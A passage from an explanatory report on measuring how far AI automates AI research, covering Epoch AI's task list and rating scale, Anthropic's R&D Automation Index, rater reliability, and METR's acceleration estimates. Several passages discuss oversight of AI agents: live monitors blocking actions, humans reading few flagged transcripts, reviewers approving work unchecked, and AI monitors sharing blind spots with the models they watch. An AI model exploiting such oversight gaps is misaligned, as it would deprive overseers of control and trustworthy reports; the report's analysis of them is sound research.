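Denain, Kwon and Ho want future versions of the list to be "more mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive". Ideally, each piece of research work would fall under exactly one task. In the June version, tasks overlap even in the category they describe most fully. For example, restarting a training run after a chip fails falls under both 4.1, which includes restoring runs, and 4.2, which includes making clusters quick to recover. An AI system that learned to handle such failures might raise the ratings for both tasks, and a forecaster who counted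 tasks would then count one advance as two.

Overlaps like these come from the wording, and a careful editor could remove most of them. Changes in the work itself are harder to deal with.

AI may make some tasks unnecessary without doing them. The authors give the example of summary memos, which human researchers write because their colleagues can't read every log and result. AI systems might not need memos if they can pass information to each other in other ways. Suppose a list has sixty tasks, AI has automated thirty of them, and six of the other thirty exist only to help humans keep up. If those six stay on the list, the share of tasks automated can't rise above 90%, even at a company where AI does all the research. Deleting them would raise the share from 50% to 56% without any improvement in AI.

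A memo may also be worth keeping even when AI doesn't need it. If humans still have to approve the next training run, they need an understandable account of the evidence. Whether the task is obsolete therefore depends on how much control the company wants people to keep, which the list's authors can't decide.

AI also creates work. Once AI agents do much of the coding, people have to decide what the agents may do, watch for dangerous actions and check what they produce. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code at Anthropic, human review of that code became the bottleneck. Reviewing code is an old task, but it used to be a much smaller part of the job.

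Overseeing the agents is closer to a new task. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this oversight, AI's share of the research, and the use of computing power. Agents already make far more decisions than people could check by hand. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and that a live monitoring system had blocked about one action in 47,000. A second system reviews actions after the agents have taken them and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further examination, of which about 50 go to a human.

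Somebody has to read those fifty transcripts and decide that fifty is enough. If a task list leaves out such work, the automated share could approach 100% while the company's researchers stayed as busy as ever with unlisted tasks. Adding the new tasks would fix this, but it would also immediately lower the share. The authors plan to add tasks and rate the list again as AI improves. They would need to rate the old and new lists side by side at least once so that readers could separate progress in AI from changes to the list.

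This would not help if AI systems began doing research in ways that humans don't. A researcher tests one optimizer carefully because people and chips are scarce. A company with a vast number of AI workers might instead try thousands of variations and keep whatever worked, without anybody forming a hypothesis or explaining the result. Denain, Kwon and Ho raise the general possibility in a footnote, conceding that a list based on human workflows "would completely miss the action". Tasks such as forming hypotheses could then keep low ratings for years because nobody used AI for them, even while the models improved faster than ever.

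## How does the 0-to-5 automation rating work?

In their post for Epoch AI, Denain, Kwon and Ho call their ratings "quite subjective" and don't combine them into an average or an automated share. The ratings describe AI as of June 2026, so a task they rated 3 might deserve a 4 by December.

### The six levels

Writing experiment code is a useful example because AI could do none, some or all of it. The examples in the last column below are hypothetical and use the optimizer experiment. The companion document has its own examples.

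| Rating | Level | What AI does and what people do | Writing code for the optimizer experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher writes every line |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking things up, but people work as before | The researcher asks a chatbot for the name of a PyTorch function |
| 2 | Assists | AI speeds up or improves parts of the task; a person does most of the work and reviews everything | AI suggests the next few lines and drafts a test; the researcher writes the rest |
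| 3 | Collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | AI writes the optimizer, then the logging, then the test, each to detailed instructions; the researcher fits them together |
| 4 | Leads | AI completes most of the task from a general request; a person supervises, corrects and approves | The researcher asks for a fair comparison of two optimizers, notices that AI gave the old one poor settings, has it fix them and approves the code |
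| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI writes and checks the code, and the experiment goes ahead without anybody reading it |

Different things change from one level to the next. Between 1 and 2, AI starts to make a real difference to speed or quality. Between 3 and 4, people stop assigning the work piece by piece and hand over the whole task. Between 4 and 5, they stop signing off on the result. A company that requires a person to sign off on all code could therefore stay at 4 however good its AI became, while a less careful rival reached 5 with the same model. The definition of level 5 also doesn't mention quality, so an AI system that wrote poor memos without supervision would be rated 5.

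The scale also treats helping people and replacing them as stages of one process. Putka and colleagues argue that these are distinct effects, not opposite ends of a spectrum, and propose that O*NET rate every task separately for each. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) also collected separate ratings of how fully AI could do each task and how much human involvement it needs, from none to continuous. The midpoint of their involvement scale is an equal partnership that outperforms either the human or the AI alone, and they stress that neither end of the scale is better. On the 0-to-5 scale, such a partnership would probably get a 3 even if it made the researcher ten times as productive. That is reasonable for a measure of how close AI is to doing research without people, but it makes the rating a poor guide to uplift.

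### Why an average rating has no clear meaning

The scale is ordinal, meaning its numbers rank the levels but don't measure the distance between them. Going from 3 to 4 may take a much larger improvement in AI than going from 1 to 2, or a smaller one. Any other increasing numbers would rank the levels just as well, so an average rating depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

Which of two companies has the higher average rating can depend on the numbers assigned to the levels. If company A rates its two tasks 3 and 3, and company B rates the same two 1 and 4, A has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. If "leads" were numbered 8 instead of 4, and "autonomous" 9 instead of 5, the levels would stay in the same order, but B's average would rise to 4.5 and pass A's. The share of tasks at or above a given level is easy to interpret and doesn't depend on the numbering. In this example, AI leads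 on none of A's tasks and half of B's with either set of numbers.

Published estimates of AI exposure have a similar problem. *Who Counts as Exposed?* examines a widely used 2023 index, for which GPT-4 sorted O*NET tasks into categories. A task counts as 1 if AI alone could halve the time it takes, and as 0 if AI couldn't do so even with extra software or image processing. Tasks for which AI would need those additions conventionally count as one half. With that convention, 36.2 million American workers are in occupations with an exposure above 0.5. The figure is 5.5 million if the middle category counts as 0, and 74.1 million if it counts as 1.

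The paper's calibrated index gives fewer exposed workers than the 2023 index when the middle category gets half credit, but more when it gets no credit. The paper calls the size of this credit "a choice that no data can settle".

The share of tasks at or above a chosen level also has a weakness, because it changes only when a task crosses that level. If AI improved from 0 to 3 on every task, the share at level 4 or above would stay at zero. Publishing the share at or above each level from 1 to 5 would avoid this and take only one line of a table.

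### Counting tasks or counting hours

To calculate a share, one also has to decide how much each task counts. Take an imaginary researcher with a 40-hour week:

| Task | Hours | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Writing experiment code | 16 | 4 |
| Monitoring runs | 8 | 3 |
| Analyzing results | 8 | 3 |
| Choosing experiments | 4 | 2 |
| Writing memos | 4 | 4 |

Two of the five tasks are at level 4 or above, so the automated share is 40% by number of tasks. They take 20 of the 40 hours, so the automated share is 50% by time.

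Now suppose the list splits coding into four tasks of four hours each, all at level 4. Five of the eight tasks are then at level 4, so the share by number rises to 62.5%, although neither the AI nor the researcher's week has changed. The share by time stays at 50%.

Weighting by hours gives this protection only if the new, smaller tasks keep the old rating. Monitoring might consist of six hours of spotting faults and restarting runs, which should be rated 4, and two hours of deciding whether a run is worth saving, which should be rated 2. Splitting only that task raises the share by time from 50% to 65%. The new figure is more accurate, but it isn't comparable with the old one unless the company also rates the new tasks for earlier dates.

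The hours each task takes also change, partly because of AI. If AI cut the researcher's coding time from 16 hours to 4 and nothing else changed, the week would shrink to 28 hours, with 8 of them at level 4. The automated share by time would fall from 50% to 29% because AI had become more useful. One solution is to keep using the hours from a base year. Another is to estimate how long each task would take without AI, which will get harder as fewer people remember working that way.

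Researchers who score O*NET tasks weight them in many different ways. Putka and colleagues describe one study that gives core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones, others that weight tasks by importance, frequency or working time, and one that simply counts them. For some purposes, the choice makes little difference. In *Digitised workflows and a workforce segment overlooked by conventional AI exposure measures*, an AI model scored all 18,796 O*NET tasks from 0 to 5 on several dimensions. Across 923 occupations, scores with equal weights and scores with importance weights had a correlation of 0.979. But that comparison covers occupations as different as roofers and travel agents, whose scores would differ under almost any weights. The two sets of scores still differed by an average of 0.29 points on the five-point scale, which could matter to a company tracking small changes in a single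 occupation.

Hours are also an imperfect measure of importance. Choosing experiments takes the imaginary researcher only four hours, but a bad choice can waste the other 36. No set of weights is right for every purpose, so anyone who publishes an automated share should state which weights they used and, ideally, give the result with another set.

### Would two raters agree?

A one-level disagreement about ratings can have a large effect on the automated share. If a more generous rater gave monitoring and analysis a 4 instead of a 3, the researcher's automated share by time would rise from 50% to 90%. If a stricter rater gave coding a 3, the share would fall to 10%.

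To find out how much raters disagree, a company could have several people rate the same tasks separately, with the same evidence in front of them. The percentage of identical ratings can mislead, since two people who give almost everything a 3 will often agree by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

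An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version for ordinal scales counts ratings of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 0 and 5. Researchers often regard 0.7 as the minimum for acceptable reliability.

Shao and colleagues had 52 AI experts rate 844 O*NET tasks, with at least two experts per task. Alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.54 for how fully AI could automate a task and 0.51 for how much human involvement the task needs, even with extra reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together. These values mean the experts disagreed about half as much as would be expected by chance. They all had experience developing AI agents, so unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed.

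They may have known less about the jobs. Putka and colleagues point out that one person rarely understands both a job and what AI can do, and that averaging many ratings won't make up for knowledge the raters all lack. AI research is unusual because the people who do the job are also experts on AI. A frontier company's own researchers are probably the best-informed raters, though they have an interest in how advanced their employer looks. Outsiders such as Denain, Kwon and Ho are more independent but can't watch the work.

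Raters can also discuss their ratings with each other. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, asked experts to rate AI on 13 occupational tasks in two online surveys within three months. A week after each survey, the experts saw how the group had rated the tasks and discussed the results for three hours. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings about what a task involves, but it can also pressure people to conform. A company that tried this should publish the individual ratings along with the final ones.

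### AI models as raters

AI models can rate thousands of tasks cheaply, and Anthropic later used one to rate its own research. In *Nine Raters, One Index*, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested how much such ratings depend on the choice of model. They gave nine models the same instructions and asked how far AI could help with 44 work activities in each of 25 occupational groups. The models ranked the activities similarly, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.92 between pairs of models. But the share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

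Other comparisons have found the same pattern. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025), eight models agreed substantially on the order of tasks but only moderately on the scores. For some tasks, about half the models gave a score near zero and the other half gave a high one, so hardly any scores were near the average. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026) compared two Claude models on 3,666 O*NET tasks and found that one consistently gave higher scores. Adjusting for this raised alpha from 0.65 to 0.71.

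Henseke and colleagues deal with the problem by using only the order of the scores, which is enough for economists who want to know which jobs are more exposed than others. Tracking the automation of AI research requires the scores themselves. If every task moved from 2 to 4 in a year, AI research would have changed greatly, but the order of the tasks would be the same.

Tracking also requires a stable rater, and AI companies replace their models every few months. Henseke and colleagues found that running the same model again barely changed its ordering of the tasks, with a reliability of 0.96 for one model and 0.89 for another, where 1 would be a perfect match. Reliability between versions of Google's models was only 0.75, about the same as between models from different companies. A company that replaced its AI rater halfway through the year could mistake the new model's tendency to give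 higher ratings for progress in automation. To avoid this, the company could have the new model redo the earlier ratings using the same evidence.

Averaging the nine models' ratings raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96. The ratings could still be wrong, because the models may have learned the same mistaken beliefs about AI from similar training data.

Ratings are probably least reliable for the most disputed tasks. In *Digitised workflows*, a model scored each task on how digital it is, how physical it is and how much judgement it requires. When the researchers reworded their instructions for 100 tasks, agreement between the old and new scores was 0.85 for digital content and 0.90 for physical work, but only 0.55 for judgement. If the same holds for AI research, rewording could most easily change the ratings for tasks that require research taste.

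Simpler questions may help. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), three AI models from different companies gave the same answer to a yes-or-no screening question about physical requirements for 94% to 95% of nearly 18,000 O*NET tasks. Physical requirements are easier to judge than autonomy, but "Did a person read the code before it ran?" has a factual answer, and a few questions like it would settle most disputes over whether a rating should be 4 or 5.

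### Replacing judgement with tests

Denain, Kwon and Ho see "a ton of room" for better ratings and suggest internal benchmarks, which are tests that a company builds from its own work. They hope an improved version could eventually become a metric that forecasters can extrapolate.

To measure how well an AI system monitors training runs, a company could collect records of runs that failed, cut each record off just before the trouble began, and count how often the system identified the fault and proposed the right fix. The company could give every new model the same test, and a more generous rater couldn't raise the score.

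Someone would still have to decide what test score counts as a rating of 4. The scale also depends partly on use, so an AI system that diagnosed every failed run in the test could still be rated 0 at a company whose engineers never used it.

Tests for research taste would be harder to build. A company could use its past decisions to test whether AI can tell which post-training recipes are worth scaling up, but it knows only how the recipes it scaled up turned out. If the AI prefers a recipe the company dropped, the company would have to pay to scale it up to find out whether the AI's taste is better than its researchers'.

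## What did Anthropic find when it rated its own research?

On 17 September 2026, three months after Denain, Kwon and Ho published their task list, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which rates its own research on a scale with the same six levels. By Anthropic's count, its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic published the index as part of an argument about slowing AI down. Days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) presents the index and two other measures as a way to put that plan into practice. Anthropic also says it wants the public to know more of what AI companies know about themselves. Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic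 Institute wrote the text and Jack Clark set the direction of the research, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers.

### The same levels applied to different tasks

Anthropic's levels run from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). IT之家 and a Reuters story on KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, both report that the company adopted them from Epoch AI. The wording also matches Epoch's, including AL3, "AI collaborates", where people direct AI closely, and AL4, "AI leads", where people supervise it and approve the result.

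Anthropic sorted about 15,000 of its own tasks from July 2026 into 378 specific entries. Neither news report credits Epoch AI with these categories. The two lists divide the work differently, so 26% on Anthropic's list doesn't mean Claude leads a quarter of the sixty-odd tasks on the June list.

The ratings also describe different things. Denain, Kwon and Ho judged each kind of work in general, while Anthropic rated how its own staff and models had divided the work, then published the share of work at or above certain levels.

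### How Claude rated the work

IT之家 reports that Anthropic assembled the tasks, then used Claude to investigate how they were carried out and how much AI had contributed. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, then assigned the automation levels.

Suppose one sampled task was comparing two optimizers. The first model might find a researcher's message asking an agent to run a fair test, the agent's code, a reply pointing out that the old optimizer had poor settings, and the researcher's approval of the corrected version. The judge would probably rate that task AL4. If the messages showed the researcher dictating each step, it should choose AL3.

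The two jobs are separate, so the model that gathers the evidence doesn't also choose the score. But the judge depends on what the first model finds. If the researcher had told a colleague in person exactly which settings the agent should use, the records might contain only a short request and a finished experiment. The task would then look like AL4 even though people had made most of the decisions.

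The sample is large enough to keep sampling error small. If the judge rated 15,000 independently sampled tasks and put 26% of them at AL4, the margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. If it gave one rating to each of the 378 specific entries, and we treat those as a random sample of possible entries, the margin would be about 4 points. Neither margin accounts for mistakes in the records or in how the judge read them, and rating more tasks wouldn't reduce those mistakes.

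### Results for August 2026

Park gives the three published shares: 26% at AL4, more than 90% at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. By subtraction, more than 64% were at AL3 and less than 10% were below it.

| Level | Share of measured work |
|---|---|
| AL5, AI is autonomous | 0% |
| AL4, AI leads | 26% |
| AL3, AI collaborates | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2, AI assists at most | Less than 10% |

Most of the work was therefore at AL3, where people still direct AI closely, make the decisions and fit the results together. AI does large parts of almost everything in the table, so the ratings don't mean that AI does 90% of the research or that people do 74% of it.

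The share of code written by Claude gives a very different impression. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase as of November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). But a researcher who specifies every function and has Claude type it has handed over only the writing, not the whole task. The index is more informative than the share of code because it separates the two.

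The headline figures don't separate coding from choosing experiments, or monitoring runs from interpreting results. Other evidence suggests that Claude leads mostly in carrying out work people have chosen. Pistillo and colleagues conclude from public sources that frontier companies are close to handing all the execution of research to AI, while people still set the higher-level directions and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop. They also cite an Anthropic project in which AI agents designed every experiment and a human's only meaningful role was to set the direction. That arrangement would fit the definition of AL4 well, but one project can't show how common it is.

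Safety work took up roughly 6% of Anthropic's research computing in the week of 13 to 20 July. For research carried out by AI, the share was 12%. Safety work may suit AI agents better, or the largest training runs may use so much computing power that they lower the overall percentage. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautioned that it counted work that advances both safety and capability as capability work, and that safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model. The difference between 6% and 12% is therefore weak evidence of how many safety tasks Claude leads.

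### What the 26% counts

Accounts of the index usually describe the 26% as a share of "work", but EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) describes the figure of more than 90% as a share of tasks. A share of work can be very different from a share of tasks. If each of the 378 specific entries counted equally, 26% would be about 98 of them. But if entries were weighted by how often they appeared in the records, a few common jobs, such as fixing a failed test, could make up most of the 26%.

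When AI is cheap to run, counting tasks by volume can overstate how much human work it has taken over, because agents also do work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, such as running a minor experiment fifty times. KSL reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. Suppose people at a company keep completing 100 tasks a week, and agents begin to lead 35 extra ones. AI then leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, without having taken over anything people used to do. Counting each kind of task once would avoid this, but it would give a rare chore as much weight as the company's main activity.

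Written records probably also overstate AI's contribution. An agent leaves a log of nearly everything it does, while a researcher who has an idea in the shower and talks it over at lunch may leave one line in Slack. The AI researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 said most of their communication was informal. A sample of documented work would therefore tend to miss the human contribution people most want to measure, which is choosing what to study. Anthropic could test for this by asking a few dozen researchers to keep diaries for a week and comparing the diaries with the records.

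### From under 1% to 26% in six months

The rise since February is more striking than the level. KSL reports a starting point of 1% in March, while IT之家 and Pistillo and colleagues report less than 1% in February. These figures can both be true, and the rise is steep from either starting point.

Part of the steepness could come from the rating scale. If many tasks were nearly at AL4 in February, a modest improvement in Claude could bring a large group of them to AL4 within months. Tasks that depend on each other might also reach AL4 together, as Demirer and colleagues' model of adjacent steps would predict. The monthly shares of tasks at AL2 and AL3 since February would help show whether this happened.

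Two points are also too few for a forecast. Extending a straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August gives 51% in February 2027. But a share can't pass 100%, so forecasters often extend the odds instead:

odds = share at AL4 ÷ share below AL4

The odds rose about 35-fold, from 1/99 to 26/74. Another 35-fold rise would bring the share to about 92%. Both methods fit the two observations perfectly, but their projections differ by 41 points after only six months.

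Anthropic drew the task list from July's work. If it rated the same tasks for February, it left out any that had disappeared by July and included some that hardly existed in February because they came with the agents. In that case, the rise in AI's share of the work actually done each month could differ from the published figure.

Anthropic expects the numbers to shift if companies coordinate to slow down. For example, a rule requiring people to approve each step would lower the index. Anthropic plans to publish the figures regularly.

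### The line between "collaborates" and "leads"

Wheatley explains that this line attracts so much attention because, beyond it, AI might begin to make consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. But the definition of AL4 doesn't require AI to make such decisions. A task still counts as led by Claude if a researcher chooses the question, asks Claude for an answer and approves the result.

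Pistillo and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary, where they take the rise to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing AI agents important decisions, such as safety assessments and deployment decisions. The index doesn't support that reading, because a task can reach AL4 without containing any such decision. Later in the report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the transfer and interpret AL4 more carefully, as meaning that people plausibly no longer have to make the small decisions on the way to a goal.

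When Claude leads an optimizer comparison, it may choose the baseline, the size of the test models and the number of repetitions, and each of these small decisions can affect which optimizer wins. A researcher who approves the conclusion without checking them has given up some influence over the research, even if Claude made none of the decisions listed in the company's procedures.

Because so much work is at AL3, the result is very sensitive to how generously the judge reads the definition. Suppose Claude really leads 10% of the work (AL4) and collaborates on 80% (AL3). A judge that mistakenly promoted one in five AL3 tasks to AL4 would add 16 percentage points and report that Claude leads 26%. The opposite mistake has a smaller effect. A judge that demoted one in five genuine AL4 tasks would report 26% when the true share was 32.5%.

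February's low figure is some evidence that the judge was not that generous. If Claude was already collaborating on 40% of the work by then, an equally generous judge would have rated 8% of the work AL4, but Anthropic reports less than 1%. This argument assumes that the same judge rated both months from equally good records. It also assumes that the AL3 tasks were about as close to the AL4 threshold in February as in August, which may not be true.

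The line between AL4 and AL5 is uncertain for another reason. No measured work reached AL5, so a person presumably had some part in all of it. But Pistillo and colleagues warn that the volume of AI output pushes reviewers towards approving work without properly checking it. They estimate that Anthropic's safety reviewers read at most about 0.0001% of agent transcripts. This doesn't contradict the finding that no work reached AL5, because researchers also look at results from their own agents, outside the safety review. Still, a researcher who approves everything in ten seconds isn't really supervising, and the approval record would look the same as if they had spent an hour reading.

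### A company and a model rating themselves

A high number would advertise Claude and support Amodei's case that AI has begun to build its successors. But Anthropic also has a reason to prefer a low number, because it has promised stronger precautions once automation passes certain thresholds. METR, an outside group with unusual access, was less reassured than Anthropic about whether the models had reached such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company's errors about its own automation may therefore understate it as well as exaggerate it.

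Using Claude as the judge avoids relying on grades from employees who might want a particular answer. But Claude may make the same errors as the model it rates. If one Claude model misses a flaw in an experiment, another reading the record may miss it too, and may not notice how much a person did to repair it. Pistillo and colleagues raise the same concern about AI systems that monitor agents for dangerous actions, and cite Anthropic among their sources for it.

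EconoTimes reports that Anthropic acknowledges using its own models for the evaluation and calls the index an early-stage tool. According to Park's summary, outside verification would require a third party, or another company's model, to check the judge. Disagreement from another model would be very informative, but agreement would be only partly reassuring because models from different companies can share mistaken beliefs. The nine models in Henseke and colleagues' comparison differed so widely that a second judge could easily change Anthropic's 26% figure by ten points or more.

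Human graders would be a better check, and they could keep the work manageable by grading a random sample. If independent researchers graded 400 of the 15,000 tasks and put 26% at AL4, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way. At fifteen minutes a task, the grading would take 100 hours. Anthropic held a workshop before publication where outside experts looked for weaknesses in its proposal. That kind of review can improve the method, but the experts would need the underlying records to tell whether the judge had applied it correctly.

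The index measures how people and models divide the work inside one company, and none of these checks would make it a test of research ability. EconoTimes makes this point about a forecast that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel heard from an unnamed contact at Anthropic, who expected AI to surpass human researchers at AI research within nine months. The index can't settle that forecast. Claude might lead a quarter of the tasks because it does them better than people, or because it does them adequately and people would rather spend their time on something else.

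### Could outsiders repeat it?

Outsiders can copy Anthropic's method, but they can't repeat its measurement because the company's records are confidential. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Anthropic's index is more detailed than most such releases, but it is also voluntary, so the company could change the method or stop publishing.

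Anthropic proposes placing independent evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access to processes, systems and data comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as this one, verify safety practices and report incidents. With that access, they could regrade a sample, interview the people involved and find out how much work was never recorded.

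Whether the public would learn what they found depends on the terms. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October, it could share its main conclusions freely. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information that could help other developers. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through the assessment.

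The index should be easier to verify in public than most of that evidence, because the result of a check reveals so little. An evaluator who reported "we regraded 400 tasks and put 21% at AL4, against the company's 26%" would disclose nothing about how Anthropic trains its models. The evaluator could also publish how often people and Claude disagreed on a task, and in which direction. Even that wouldn't show how Anthropic compares with a rival, since AI companies have no common method for dividing up and rating their work.

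## Does more automation of tasks mean faster AI progress?

The automated share measures how much of the work AI does. Forecasters care more about acceleration, which is how much faster AI improves because AI helps to build it. To estimate acceleration from the automated share, they first have to work out how much uplift AI gives researchers, and then how much that uplift speeds up progress. The effect can shrink a lot at either step, so a large automated share can lead to little acceleration.

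### Amdahl's law

Take a job that used to need one unit of time. AI does a share p of it s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The slow part still needs 1 − p and the fast part now needs p/s. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

An s of ten is realistic for some tasks. The Next Web describes an upgrade at Anthropic that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude found and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally have taken people two to three days. If AI does half of a job ten times faster, the whole job goes 1.8 times faster, and if it does 90% of the job at that speed, the whole job goes 5.3 times faster.

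| Share of time AI speeds up (p) | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

The gains come mainly when automation is already high, as the last column shows. A forecaster who expects every extra ten points of automation to help equally will overestimate the early gains and underestimate the later ones.

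The share p is a share of working time before AI, so a count of tasks can't replace it. The automation ratings don't give s either, because they describe how closely people direct the AI. A task at level 4 might go twice as fast as before or fifty times as fast.

The formula should also include tasks below the highest rating. If Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's research, and those tasks take 26% of the time, then even unlimited speed on them would make the research only 1.35 times faster overall. But AI also helps with tasks where people direct it closely. Suppose it makes work ten times faster on the 26% it leads and three times faster on another 64% where it collaborates, and doesn't help with the last 10%. Research is then about 2.9 times faster overall, and the collaborative tasks contribute more of that speed-up than the tasks AI leads.

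Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same, which it rarely does when part of it gets faster. A team that used to test one optimizer might now test five, and the law doesn't count whatever the company learns from the other four, so it can understate the gain from AI. Asking how long this year's work would take without AI can overstate the gain, because nobody would have done some of that work by hand.

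### Chips as the second input

Suppose the optimizer experiment takes two days of coding, five days of training and one day of analysis. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the experiment takes 6.2 days instead of eight, a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The researcher can use the time saved to prepare more experiments, but those also need chips.

Economists describe this kind of dependence with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of each input. One illustrative choice for AI research is:

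research output = labour^0.4 × compute^0.6

Here compute means the computing power available for experiments. Doubling both inputs doubles the output. Working ten times faster on 90% of the job multiplies effective labour by 5.3. If AI makes this possible and the company gets no more chips, output rises by a factor of 5.3^0.4, or about 1.9. Doubling output through labour alone would take 5.7 times as much labour.

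The exponents 0.4 and 0.6 are guesses, and so is the shape of the formula. It belongs to a family known as Cobb–Douglas, which fixes how easily one input can stand in for the other. Economists measure that ease by the elasticity of substitution, σ, and a more general formula lets it vary:

research output = (0.4 × labour^r + 0.6 × compute^r)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

As σ approaches 1, this becomes the Cobb–Douglas formula. When σ is 0, the inputs are needed in fixed proportions, so extra labour is useless without extra chips.

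| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 5.3 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 1.9 | No limit |
| 2 | 2.3 | No limit |

The elasticity is high if researchers can replace experiments with thought, for instance by catching bugs before a run starts or learning more from small models. It is low if they can't tell whether an idea works without training a large model on it. At 5.3 times the labour, the difference between an elasticity of 0.5 and one of 2 is noticeable but not dramatic. With millions of AI researchers, an elasticity of 0.5 gives a 70% gain, while an elasticity of 2 gives an intelligence explosion. So people can agree on how much AI helps today and still disagree completely about what full automation would do.

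### What METR found at Anthropic

Another approach ignores tasks and measures how fast the models improve. METR did this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

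In its 5 November assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times that rate would not be surprising. The conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers. AP (2026) described the finding more broadly, saying Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

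The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025 the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make Anthropic's acceleration look larger than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

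Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that one could see a single jump in the public models alone, with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, and otherwise the usual pace. Including the internal models makes that interpretation hard to defend and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. An outsider who relied on released models would have seen the change later and less clearly.

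METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. With the estimate of 1.4, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.3 times the old rate.

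Readers can't check this step because of Anthropic's redactions. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's very unsure how to combine it. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Given Amdahl's law, this is the most important claim, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

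In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had significantly sped up its research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two.

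### From lines of code to research

Before METR's assessment, outsiders mostly had to estimate acceleration from what Anthropic published about its staff. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors to Anthropic's codebase merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cautions that this figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

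Kwa (2026) tried to work out how much more. Thomas Kwa works at METR, but the calculation is his own and some of his colleagues disagree with it. He treats code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking and talking to colleagues, as two inputs to research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI hasn't helped with the rest, the Cobb–Douglas formula gives:

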